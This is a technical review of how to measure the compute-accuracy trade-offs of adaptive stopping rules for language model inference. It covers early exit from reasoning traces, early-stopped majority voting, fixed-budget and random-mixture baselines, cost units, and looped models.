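# Measuring compute-accuracy trade-offs of adaptive stopping rules for language model inference

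## What a stopping rule is and what has to be measured

A stopping rule for language model inference is a procedure that decides, while a model works on a question, whether to use more compute or return an answer now. This decision matters for reasoning models because they write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before they answer, and every token (a word or piece of a word) in that trace takes compute. Longer traces give better answers on average, but on a particular question the model may have had the answer long before it finished writing.

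The simplest way to use less compute is a static budget, which gives every question the same number of tokens or samples. An adaptive rule is meant to do better by giving hard questions more than easy ones. Its success is hard to measure because the same rule can save a lot of compute compared with one reasonable baseline and little compared with another.

### Two families of rule

Some rules cut short a single reasoning trace. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines such a method as one that picks a position before the natural end of the trace, inserts the marker that normally closes the reasoning, and has the model answer from what it has written so far. Many methods find the position using probes, which are short interruptions that ask the model for a provisional answer and then let the reasoning continue as if it had not been interrupted.

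*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example of what probes return. The problem is to find Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. Probes after 0 and 128 tokens both returned 99, which is Allen's age today. Probes after 256 and 384 tokens returned 112 and 119. Every probe from 512 tokens onward returned 109, so the second half of the trace did not change the answer. But a rule that stops as soon as two successive probes agree would have stopped at 128 tokens with the wrong answer.

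Other rules cut short a series of samples. They build on self-consistency, which draws a fixed number of independent answers to the same question, often 40, and returns the most frequent one. In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed number with a test after each sample that ends sampling if one answer leads so clearly that further samples are unlikely to overturn it. Later methods vary the test. According to the overview in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), some stop based on how stable the answers are, some set the number of samples from the question's estimated difficulty, and some evaluate the reasoning paths along with the answers. The rule in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) also uses prior information to decide when the answers are consistent enough.

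### Checkpoint, signal, threshold, stop

Both families run the same loop. Nguyen and colleagues describe it for a single trace. A checkpoint function picks the moments at which to look, say every few hundred tokens. At each checkpoint a verifier turns the trace so far into a signal, usually one number. If the signal reaches a threshold, the method closes the reasoning and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the model carries on to the next checkpoint. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, write *s*ₜ for the signal at step *t* and λ for the threshold, so that the stopping time is

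τ = min { *t* ≥ 1 : *s*ₜ ≥ λ },

the first step at which the signal is high enough. A trace that never gets there runs to its end or to the length cap. In repeated sampling a checkpoint falls after each finished answer, the signal is the strength of the leading answer's majority, and stopping means returning the leader.

Verifiers differ a good deal in how much compute they add. A small classifier can read the hidden states, which are the model's internal activations, and adds almost no compute because the model produces them anyway. Measuring the model's confidence usually takes a few extra tokens per checkpoint. Comparing complete provisional answers requires generating them, which can take thousands of tokens each time when the answer is a long program.

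The threshold λ makes measurement difficult because each value gives a different operating point, a pair of accuracy and average compute. With a high λ, the rule seldom stops early, so it uses nearly as much compute as full reasoning and returns nearly the same answers. With a low λ, it often stops early and makes more mistakes. Sweeping λ traces a curve through these operating points. Wang, Suresh and colleagues point out that an operator who sets a threshold instead of a budget still has to choose a number, often on a scale that is harder to interpret than a token count. They also found that the curves for different signals cross, so no single signal was the most efficient at every level of permitted error.

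Comparing methods at one operating point each therefore cannot settle which is better. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, tested this on Ouro, a model that runs the same block of layers up to four times and can in principle stop after fewer passes. The study compared two stopping signals, Ouro's built-in exit gate and a separately trained classifier, on 8,517 test questions. For each signal, Pagadala first chose the setting that used the least compute while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on development questions. The built-in gate then saved more compute, by 2.2 percentage points of the four-pass budget. When Pagadala also required a statistical upper bound on the loss to stay within one point, the classifier saved more on the same test questions, by 5.3 points.

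Published comparisons often report only one compute-accuracy point per method. For example, the main plot in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026) shows each method only at its best-performing configuration, so readers can't tell from it how the methods would rank at other levels of compute.

### Four quantities and one example

Comparing stopping rules requires at least four quantities. Accuracy is the share of questions for which the rule returns the correct answer. Mean compute is the average compute used per question, which should include any used by the verifier. The distribution of compute shows how much usage varies across questions; its 95th percentile, for example, is the amount that 95% of questions do not exceed. The false-stop rate measures how often the rule stops early and returns a wrong answer, though studies differ in which wrong answers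 they count and what they divide by.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions with a cap of 4,000 tokens on each trace. It reaches the right answer after 500 tokens on 60 questions and after 2,000 tokens on another 30, but does not reach it within the cap on the last 10. For simplicity, we assume that every trace runs to the cap unless something stops it, that an answer stays right once it is right, and that checking takes no compute.

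An ideal rule that stops each trace at the first correct answer uses 60 × 500 + 30 × 2,000 + 10 × 4,000 = 130,000 tokens, or 1,300 per question, and answers 90% correctly. Always running to the 4,000-token cap gives the same accuracy, so the rule saves 67.5% of the tokens. That figure is misleading because a static budget of 2,000 tokens is also 90% accurate, and the rule saves only 35% against that budget. Of the 2,700 tokens per question that the rule saves against the cap, 2,000 could be saved just by lowering the cap.

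The result is similar with real models. Dong and colleagues compared a trained stopping rule with static budgets across 15 combinations of model and task, holding both to the same limit on questions lost by stopping. Compared with full reasoning, the trained rule saved an average of 22.7% of the generated tokens, and the static budgets saved 20.5%.

Another way to isolate the rule's contribution is to compare accuracy at matched average compute. Aggarwal and colleagues did this for repeated sampling. For each threshold of their rule, they gave the fixed-size vote the same average number of samples. In the example, the baseline must also use 1,300 tokens on average. It can do so by giving 2,000 tokens to a random 53% of the questions (exactly 8 in 15) and 500 to the rest, which gets 76% right. The ideal rule therefore adds 14 points at matched average compute.

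A deployable rule has no access to whether an answer is correct, so the example also needs an imperfect rule. At a loose threshold, this rule stops at 500 tokens on all 60 easy questions and, wrongly, on 10 of the 30 slower ones. At a strict threshold, it stops none of the slower questions too early, but 20 of the easy questions run to 2,000 tokens instead of stopping at 500. The 10 hopeless questions run to the cap at either threshold.

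| Policy | Accuracy | Mean tokens | 95th percentile | Early stops with a wrong answer, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens for every question | 60% | 500 | 500 | 40 |
| 2,000 tokens for every question | 90% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 4,000 tokens for every question | 90% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Random mix of 500 and 2,000 | 76% | 1,300 | 2,000 | 24 |
| Ideal rule | 90% | 1,300 | 4,000 | 0 |
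| Imperfect rule, loose threshold | 80% | 1,150 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Imperfect rule, strict threshold | 90% | 1,600 | 4,000 | 0 |

The loose setting and the 2,000-token budget each produce 10 wrong early stops, but their accuracy differs by 10 points. The loose setting's wrong stops are on questions that more reasoning would have solved, while the budget's are all on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

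Ranking by 95th percentile reverses the ranking by mean token count. The ideal rule uses fewer tokens on average than the 2,000-token budget, but its slowest requests use twice that budget, and the 10 hopeless questions alone use 40,000 of its 130,000 tokens. The mean doesn't show this, and it can also mislead in the other direction. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) cautions that a small number of problems with extremely long traces may drive an average token count. Wang, Suresh and colleagues address the hopeless questions with a lower threshold, which ends a trace when confidence is not rising fast enough. If such a threshold ended those 10 traces at 2,000 tokens, the ideal rule's mean would fall to 1,100 and its 95th percentile to 2,000 with no loss of accuracy, but in practice it is difficult to tell hopeless questions from slow ones.

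Researchers can compute a real counterpart to the ideal rule, called a hindsight oracle, from stored traces and known answers. *Settle* (2026) used one that picked the first position from which the answer stayed correct, or the final answer if no such position existed. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B from 85.6% to 94.4% and cut tokens from 4,151 to 1,704. Much of the accuracy gain probably reflects the cap of about 8,000 tokens, because with twice that cap, the oracle raised accuracy only from 94.0% to 95.4%. It still cut tokens from 4,809 to 2,065.

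An oracle of this kind shows the most that a stopping rule could gain, and deployable rules may achieve very little of that gain. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), an oracle that stopped each trace at its best checkpoint raised accuracy by 1.8 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, with uncertainty ranges that reach down to zero, while saving 39% of the tokens. None of the 44 deployable configurations tried on the smaller model, or of the 21 tried on the larger, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. An oracle can improve accuracy only because real models, contrary to the example's assumption, sometimes abandon a correct answer when they reason further, as *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also documents.

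### The frontier, and mixing two budgets at random

The trade-off can be shown by plotting each policy's mean compute on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A policy is on the frontier if no other available policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Among the three static budgets in the example, the 4,000-token budget is off the frontier because the 2,000-token budget reaches the same accuracy with half the compute. The 500-token and 2,000-token budgets remain.

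So does every point on the straight line between them. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, a benchmark for systems that send each query to one of several models, give the argument. Flip a weighted coin for each question, and use the policy with cost *c*₂ and accuracy *a*₂ with probability *t*, and the policy with cost *c*₁ and accuracy *a*₁ otherwise. Because expectations add, the mixture has

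expected cost = *t c*₂ + (1 − *t*) *c*₁  and  expected accuracy = *t a*₂ + (1 − *t*) *a*₁.

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, this pair moves along the line from one policy to the other. In the example, the line rises from 60% accuracy at 500 tokens to 90% at 2,000, or two points per 100 tokens, and reaches 76% at 1,300 tokens. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses the same idea in its definition of the frontier, which must be convex. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) draw their frontier as a convex hull because one can always use one agent 30% of the time and another 70%.

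The coin flip does not depend on the question, so whatever a stopping rule achieves above the line must come from information in the question or in the trace. Hu and colleagues accordingly regard a router as significant only if it beats the best random mix of the models it chooses from. The choice of baseline can greatly change the apparent gain. In the example, a single static budget of 1,300 tokens gets only 60% right, because none of the slower questions is finished by then. The ideal rule would appear to add 30 points over that budget, but it adds only 14 over the mixture. For this reason, *VidRouteBench* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark for choosing among video generators, takes as its baseline the best mixture that does not depend on the prompt, and reports the vertical distance above it averaged over eight budgets. This average is convenient, but two curves that cross can have the same one.

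Without the ideal rule, the frontier in the example consists of the 500-token budget, the loose setting and the strict setting. The 2,000-token budget is not on it because the strict setting reaches the same accuracy with a mean of 1,600 tokens. An operator who has promised fast answers might still prefer the 2,000-token budget, since its slowest request uses half as many tokens as the strict setting's. A frontier based on mean token use doesn't account for this difference.

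### Tokens, samples, FLOPs, money and seconds

All of this assumes an agreed unit of cost, and every unit in use leaves something out.

Counts of generated tokens omit the compute used to process the prompt and, on some serving systems, to reprocess the trace at each probe. They also count a token late in a long trace the same as an early one, although the model has more text to attend to by then. Tokenizers differ between developers, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that the same text yields different counts for Claude and GPT models. Counting samples is even coarser because it ignores their length.

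FLOPs, the arithmetic operations a computation needs, do take account of context length. For one set of probes, measuring in FLOPs instead of tokens made almost no difference. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), probing added between 0.45 and 0.85 times the original trace's tokens, and between 0.43 and 0.83 times its FLOPs. An overhead that large can cancel most of what early stopping saves. FLOPs omit the time spent moving data in and out of memory. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted memory access as well as FLOPs, and estimated that beyond 4,096 generated tokens, attending to earlier text takes 10 to 1,000 times the resources of applying the model's parameters. By that measure, small models with long traces looked much less efficient than they had in FLOPs alone.

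Operators ultimately pay in money, but prices depend on the date and the vendor. Kapoor and colleagues report that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, and that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy against tokens in three of eight benchmarks but on the frontier against dollars in only one. Price per token is even less informative because models differ in how many tokens they use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, generated about 130 million tokens on one evaluation suite, while the median model generated 63 million. Kimi K3 was also the slowest model in that comparison.

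Users notice how many seconds a response takes. That time depends on the hardware, how the server groups requests and how busy it is, so another laboratory can rarely reproduce it. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report generated tokens instead. Token counts can also mislead, because skipping computation does not always save time. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of a reported 50% cut in computation that is based on the passes a rule would skip, with no measurement of running time. Pagadala found that the released code of Ouro runs all four passes through the layers before selecting which pass to read the output from, so its early exit saves no compute.

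## Stopping a majority vote early

Self-consistency takes a majority vote over repeated answers to the same problem. It relies on the model picking its words partly at random, so that each attempt can reason differently. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, reasoned that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one correct answer, so agreement between attempts suggests that the answer is right.

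As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore settles on the model's most probable answer (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Escape Sky-High Cost*). If that answer is wrong, drawing more samples won't correct it.

The compute used by a majority vote rises in proportion to the number of samples, but many samples don't change the winning answer. When nine of the first ten answers agree, another thirty will almost never produce a different winner. The usual claim that early-stopping rules need a fraction of the samples and lose almost no accuracy comes from Adaptive-Consistency, a rule that Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2023.

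### The Beta test

After each answer, Adaptive-Consistency counts the votes for the leading answer, *v*₁, and for the runner-up, *v*₂, and ignores all other answers. Let *p* be the probability that a vote for one of these two goes to the leader. Before any votes, the test treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the votes, Bayes' rule gives *p* a density proportional to

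*p*^*v*₁ (1 − *p*)^*v*₂,

which is the Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1. The test computes the probability that *p* is greater than one half, and sampling stops when this probability exceeds 0.95.

For a unanimous vote, the probability is 1 − (1/2)^(*v*₁ + 1). At three votes to none, it is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375, so sampling continues. At four to none, it is 1 − 1/32 = 0.969, so sampling stops. At three to one, the density is 20*p*³(1 − *p*) and the probability is 0.8125, so sampling continues. With one dissenting vote, the leading answer needs six votes to stop the sampling, which moves the earliest possible stop from the fourth sample to the seventh. With two dissenting votes, it needs eight, and the earliest possible stop is the tenth sample.

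The calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a version that uses every observed answer. It performed about as well but took about 100 milliseconds, which is still negligible next to the time a model needs to write an answer. Both versions estimate whether the leading answer is the one the model is most likely to give, not whether that answer is correct.

The study covered 17 datasets of mathematics, commonsense questions, symbolic puzzles and programming, and three models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-13B and Code-davinci-002. The cap was 40 samples, except on programming tasks, where it ranged from 50 to 1,000. With the threshold at 0.95 throughout, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points.

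On the mathematics datasets, Adaptive-Consistency drew an average of 13.8 samples per question instead of 40, a 2.9-fold reduction. The paper reports a 3.3-fold reduction for the same results because it computes a ratio for each pair of model and dataset and then averages the ratios. This average gives extra weight to the easiest pairs, so it overstates what an operator would save.

The largest reduction in samples was 7.9-fold, for GPT-3.5-Turbo on Boolean Expressions, a set of 250 logic questions. The mean fell from 40 samples per question to 5.0. The paper's text reports no loss in accuracy, but its detailed results show a drop from 93.2% to 92.8%, a difference of one question. At the other extreme, Vicuna-13B still used an average of 33.8 of its 40 samples on a task called Ruin Names.

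Aggarwal and colleagues add that the accuracy differences are not statistically significant, but a test on three runs per dataset could easily miss a small loss. The small size of the measured differences is better evidence than the significance tests.

### The window rule

Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, the method of Li and colleagues, divides the sampling budget into windows, usually of five answers, and decides whether to stop after each window without calculating probabilities. If all the answers in a window are identical, it stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it draws another window. If no window is unanimous before the budget runs out, it takes a majority vote over all the answers drawn.

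On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 used an average of 8.0 samples instead of 40, and its accuracy stayed at 89.29%. On the harder competition problems of MATH, with windows of eight and a budget of 64, it still used 42.4 samples on average. The rule can almost never stop early when a model's answers seldom agree, and Llama-2 7B, which solved fewer than 8% of the MATH problems, used 62.5 of the 64 samples on average.

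### The fixed vote at equal mean samples

A saving measured against 40 or 64 samples includes samples that add little accuracy. Li and colleagues report that a fixed vote with GPT-4 on MATH got 58.9% right with 16 samples, 60.0% with 40 and 60.3% with 64. Going from 64 samples to 16 on every question would save 75% of the samples and lose 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, without any stopping rule. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) reports an even flatter curve for Llama-3-70B on MATH, where accuracy stayed near 60% from 16 samples to 1,024.

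Matching average compute, by comparing the rule with a fixed vote that uses the same mean number of samples, removes this effect. Li and colleagues make this comparison for 17 combinations of model and dataset. The window rule scored between 0 and 1.8 points higher, with an average of 0.5. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a fixed vote with about eight samples gave the same five-fold reduction in samples as the rule and scored 89.07%, against the rule's 89.29%.

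Aggarwal and colleagues found a larger advantage. At an average of ten samples on GSM8K, Adaptive-Consistency was about 3 points more accurate than a fixed vote, and up to 5 points more accurate elsewhere. The gap was widest at low sample counts. This makes sense because an extra vote on a contested question helps most when the fixed vote is small, and much less once the fixed vote's accuracy has levelled off.

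### Weighting votes by confidence

Later rules are designed to stop sooner by using more information than the vote counts. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi et al., 2025) attaches a confidence *C* to each sampled answer, based for example on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it generated. Each sample then multiplies a candidate answer's score by *C* if it returned that candidate and by (1 − *C*)/(*K* − 1) if it didn't, where *K* is the number of candidates, including a placeholder for answers not yet seen. CGES rescales the scores to add up to one and stops if the highest exceeds a threshold.

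Suppose the first two samples agree and each has a confidence of 0.9. Their answer scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the placeholder 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the answer's share is 98.8%. CGES could stop there with a threshold of 0.95, while the Beta test would need two more votes.

The researchers tested CGES on five benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter models and a cap of 16 calls. The most efficient variant that they consider deployable cut the mean number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with average accuracy 0.4 points below the full vote's 73.0%. They also ran the 2023 Beta test on the same benchmarks, and it used 8.6 calls for about the same accuracy. The Beta test therefore achieved most of the reduction, and using confidence scores removed about two more calls.

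Aghazadeh and colleagues also report that fixed votes of eight and four calls scored 71.7% and 69.0%. A random mix of the two that averages 6.7 calls would score about 70.8%. CGES scored 72.5% with the same average number of calls, a gain of about 1.7 points. This probably overstates the gain somewhat, because for each benchmark the researchers reported the lowest threshold that came within 0.2 points of the full vote, where one existed.

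Almost all of the 0.4-point average loss comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where CGES, the Beta test and the window rule each lost about 2 points. Early stopping may not be the cause. With a cap of four calls, the Beta test cannot stop before the fourth, so it should return the same answers as a fixed vote of four. The two scores are identical on the other four benchmarks, but on GPQA the Beta test scored 42.5% and the fixed vote 44.9%. A difference in how the code breaks ties or reads answers could produce this gap, and would also affect the results at 16 calls.

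### Stopping after two samples

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each vote by making the attempts less alike. The method alternates between solutions in words and solutions written as programs, which a computer runs. In the most efficient version, sampling stops as soon as any solution in words and any program give the same answer. The Beta test runs alongside in case one answer becomes dominant without such a match.

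Across five benchmarks and five models, sampling stopped after two samples on 78.6% of questions. The mean was 4.3 samples per question, 9.3 times fewer than in a majority vote over 40 written solutions. Accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 84.6% for the 40-solution vote.

The higher accuracy comes from adding programs, and early stopping slightly reduced it. A full vote over 20 written solutions and 20 programs reached up to 85.7% accuracy. To measure what the agreement signal contributes, Saparkhan and colleagues applied the Beta test alone to the same alternating samples. It reached similar accuracy with 8.2 samples, so stopping on agreement between the two formats roughly halved the number of samples needed.

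The comparison with 40 samples again favors the method. A single written solution already scored 81.4%, so the other 39 added only 3.2 points. The main results don't include a fixed vote of four or five mixed samples, so it is unclear how much of the 9.3-fold saving depends on stopping adaptively.

| Study | Fixed vote behind the headline saving | Fixed vote at the same mean | Gain over that vote |
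|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 40 samples, more for programming | Yes, at a range of thresholds | About 3 points on GSM8K at 10 samples |
| Li and colleagues | 40 or 64 samples | Yes | 0 to 1.8 points, 0.5 on average |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | 16 calls | Votes of 4 and 8, on either side of the mean | About 1.7 points at 6.7 calls, by interpolation |
| Saparkhan and colleagues | 40 samples | Not in the main results | Unknown |

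All of these figures count samples and leave out the extra waiting time when a system draws answers one after another instead of all at once.

### Majority error and answer error

A rule that stops a vote early can return a wrong answer through a majority error or an answer error. It makes a majority error when it stops on an answer that would not have won the full vote, and an answer error when it correctly identifies the model's most common answer but that answer is wrong. Only majority errors come from stopping early, since the full vote would have made the same answer errors while using more compute.

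A direct measure of majority errors is the share of questions on which the early answer differs from the full vote's. The change in accuracy is a less reliable measure. If early stopping changes the result on ten questions, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

Li and Li describe a stopping rule that never changes the full vote's output. It stops when the remaining calls cannot change the winner, assuming each adds at most one vote and leaves earlier votes unchanged. In a vote of 16 calls, for example, a leader with nine votes to none is safe because only seven calls remain. Li and Li prove that, when the set of possible answers is known, no rule can stop earlier without risking a different output. With a maximum of 16 calls, their rule saved 28–30% of them.

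Li and Li also found that a wrong answer won between 2% and 46% of the 16-call votes in which the correct answer appeared at least once, depending on the model and task. A stopping rule that always returns the same answer as the full vote would get those questions wrong too.

Saparkhan and colleagues deliberately count an early answer as safe if it is correct or if the full vote would also have been wrong. On held-out questions where a written solution and a program agreed, the answer was safe between 99.1% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the model. Stopping early therefore rarely did harm, but a smaller share of the answers were correct. The written solution and the program can both contain the same mistake, such as treating a recurring salary increase as a single one, and in such cases the full vote is usually wrong too.

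Rules with mathematical guarantees have the same limit. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier stopping rules for lacking provable control over their error rate, and propose a rule that can answer early, use the whole budget or refuse to answer. Its guarantee covers only whether an answer is the model's most probable one, and applies equally when that answer is wrong.

Because BARS can refuse questions, its results also aren't directly comparable with those of a vote that answers every question. On GSM8K, the version meant for practical use, which has no formal guarantee, drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight but declined 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it refused about half of the difficult questions.

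### Looking after every sample

With a threshold of 0.95, the Beta test can still stop with the wrong answer in the lead more than 5% of the time when a question is close. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45. The less likely answer takes the first four votes with probability 0.45⁴, or 4.1%, and the test then stops in its favour. The chance of stopping in its favour after more votes brings the total above 5%.

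In the remaining runs, the test is repeated after every sample, which gives the less likely answer more chances to get far enough ahead to stop the vote. It can also do so at 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3. Adding the probabilities of reaching these scores without stopping earlier brings the total chance of stopping on the less likely answer to 8.0% by the twelfth sample. That total can still rise, because the vote may continue to 40 samples.

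The 5% figure is valid only as an average over many questions, and only if their true splits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the test initially assumes. The error rate is lower on lopsided questions and higher on close ones, so a benchmark with many close questions can have an overall error rate above 5%.

Some of these stops on the less likely answer are not majority errors, because a full vote can also pick that answer. With the same 55–45 split, the less likely answer wins a fixed vote of 40 outright 21% of the time. If it has taken the first four votes and sampling continues to 40, the more likely answer overtakes it in only 41% of cases and ties in another 13%. A stopping rule therefore appears to make fewer errors when measured against the full vote than when measured against the model's more likely answer.

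Repeated checks also raise the window rule's chance of stopping on an answer other than the model's most likely one. Li and colleagues calculate that this chance is at most about 0.2% with windows of eight, but their calculation covers only one window and uses a normal approximation. The exact limit for one window is (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, and the chance can reach about 3% over the eight windows of a 64-sample budget. Windows of five are riskier. With a 55–45 split, the less likely answer fills the first window 1.8% of the time, and the vote stops on that answer 11.7% of the time over eight windows.

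Some rules use error bounds that remain valid no matter how often one checks the votes, but these can require more samples than a typical budget allows. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026), one such rule with a 5% error limit could not stop before the 53rd sample even when every answer agreed, so it saved no samples under a cap of 20.

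## Comparing a rule with fixed depth and with random stopping

Comparing a stopping rule with a fixed budget that uses the same average compute shows whether the rule is worth using, but not whether it stops on the right questions. A rule can choose questions well and still do worse than the fixed budget. *LEV* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately for models that answer multiple-choice questions without writing any text.

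### A model that can answer after any pass

LEV models run the same stack of layers several times, with each pass continuing from the previous pass's internal state. After every pass, a small readout gives a probability for each answer option. Song and colleagues trained all the passes together, so the model can stop after any of them and return the most likely option.

LEV-1.4B and LEV-2.6B build on Ouro and run up to four passes. LEV-3B builds on Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs two. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that the original Nanbeige model's performance fell to zero when it stopped after one pass. After LEV training, the model answered 56.2% of held-out questions correctly after one pass and 62.1% after two.

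Song and colleagues measure compute as a share of full depth, so one pass of a four-pass model counts as 0.25. A request can hold several questions about the same text, and the model must run the text through as many passes as the question that stops last. Stopping one question early therefore saves no compute if another continues. The average gives longer requests more weight.

For LEV-2.6B, a static budget means running every question to the same depth. On LevBench, a set of 4,370 questions that Song and colleagues built and froze before running any model on it, LEV-2.6B scored 46.9% after one pass, 58.6% after two, 62.6% after three and 63.6% after four. The fixed-depth frontier joins these points with straight lines, which represent mixes of neighbouring depths.

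The study compared these rules with the frontier:

- The top-probability rule stops once the most likely option reaches a threshold.
- The margin rule uses the gap between the two most likely options.
- The entropy rule uses how widely the probabilities are spread over the options.
- Patience ignores the probabilities and stops once the answer has stayed the same for one further pass, or for two.
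- A correctness predictor, which is a logistic regression, estimates whether the current answer is right. Its inputs include the probabilities and how much they changed since the previous pass.

All the rules except patience need a threshold. Song and colleagues used a labelled calibration set to choose the threshold that used the least compute while keeping accuracy within one point of full depth. For LEV-2.6B, the top probability had to reach 0.81.

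Their own rule has the same form as the correctness predictor but estimates whether the current answer matches the one after the final pass. Checking for a match doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so they could set the threshold on unlabelled questions like those in the test, requiring 98% agreement with the final pass.

### Random stopping with the same depths

The random control stops the same share of questions at each depth as the rule does, but chooses the questions at random. If the rule stops 40% of questions after one pass, the control stops a random 40% after one pass. Any difference in accuracy must then come from which questions the rule stopped at each depth.

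Song and colleagues report this control for the top-probability rule of LEV-2.6B on three question sets, called panels, that they also used to design their own rule. The top-probability rule beat random stopping by 3.8 points (95% interval 2.6 to 5.0) on Kev-Seen, which draws on the same sources as the training data. The margin was 2.5 points (1.0 to 4.0) on Kev-Transfer, which uses new sources, and 2.2 points (1.1 to 3.3) on Kev-Skills, which tests kinds of task left out of training.

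On the same three panels combined, the rule reached 75.8% accuracy at a compute level of 0.69, which is 0.2 points below the fixed-depth frontier, with an interval from 1.0 below to 0.6 above. The rule clearly picked better than chance, but running 24% of requests for two passes and 76% for three, without using any probabilities, would have done about as well.

### What spreading the depths costs

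Both results can hold because each extra pass raises accuracy by less than the one before. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with up to three passes on each. It gets 50 right at every depth, another 20 from the second pass onward and another 6 only on the third. Its accuracy is therefore 50% at a fixed depth of one pass, 70% at two and 76% at three.

If a rule stops a random half of the questions after one pass and runs the other half for three, the mean is still two passes. Accuracy is only (50 + 76) / 2 = 63%, compared with 70% at a fixed depth of two, because the second pass adds 20 points and the third adds only 6. On average, random stopping stops after one pass on 13 of the 26 questions that more passes would fix.

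| Policy, each with a mean of two passes | Fixable questions stopped too early | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes for every question | 6 | 70% |
| One pass or three, at random | 13 | 63% |
| One pass or three, chosen by an imperfect rule | 8 | 68% |
| One pass or three, chosen perfectly | 0 | 76% |

The imperfect rule scores 5 points higher than random stopping but 2 points lower than fixed depth. To match fixed depth, it would have to reduce its early stops on fixable questions from 8 to 6.

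In general, let π*ₖ* be the share of questions that stop after *k* passes and *aₖ* the accuracy when every question runs for *k* passes. Random stopping scores Σ π*ₖaₖ* on average. When the curve of *aₖ* bends downward, this is never more than the frontier's accuracy at the same mean depth, and the shortfall is the spreading loss. Then

distance to the frontier = gain over random stopping − spreading loss.

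On LevBench, stopping a random half of the questions after one pass and the rest after three would give LEV-2.6B 54.8%, almost 4 points less than using two passes for every question. On the three tuning panels, the top-probability rule beat random stopping by an average of 2.8 points and ended 0.2 points below the frontier, so random stopping was about 3 points below the frontier. The bend in the curve probably explains most of this gap. Some of it may come from how compute is counted, since a text is counted at its full depth even when some of its questions stopped early.

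The patience rule loses little accuracy by spreading its stops across depths, because it cannot stop after the first pass, where the accuracy curve is steepest. If it waits for two passes that leave the prediction unchanged, it can stop a four-pass model only at depth three or four. A random mix of those two depths lies on the frontier, so spreading loses nothing. But the rule also has little to gain, because the fourth pass adds at most one point of accuracy.

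### Results on held-out questions

The held-out results combine LevBench with Kev-Breadth, a panel of 14 datasets from five application areas. The table gives each rule's distance to the fixed-depth frontier in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Rule | LEV-1.4B | LEV-2.6B | LEV-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | −0.5 (−1.1 to +0.1) | −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.1) | +1.0 (+0.5 to +1.4) |
| Margin | −0.9 (−1.5 to −0.1) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.0) | +0.9 (+0.4 to +1.4) |
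| Entropy | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.2) | −1.6 (−2.3 to −0.9) | +0.1 (−0.4 to +0.6) |
| Patience, one unchanged pass | −0.1 (−0.5 to +0.3) | −0.1 (−0.6 to +0.3) | Not possible |
| Patience, two unchanged passes | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | Not possible |
| Correctness predictor | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.1) | −0.5 (−1.1 to +0.1) | +0.7 (+0.2 to +1.2) |
| Agreement with the final pass | +0.5 (−0.0 to +1.0) | +0.2 (−0.4 to +0.8) | +1.0 (+0.6 to +1.3) |

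LEV-2.6B answered 64.2% of questions correctly with the top-probability rule, at a compute level of 0.81, and 64.6% with the agreement rule, at 0.76. With all four passes, it answered 65.3% correctly.

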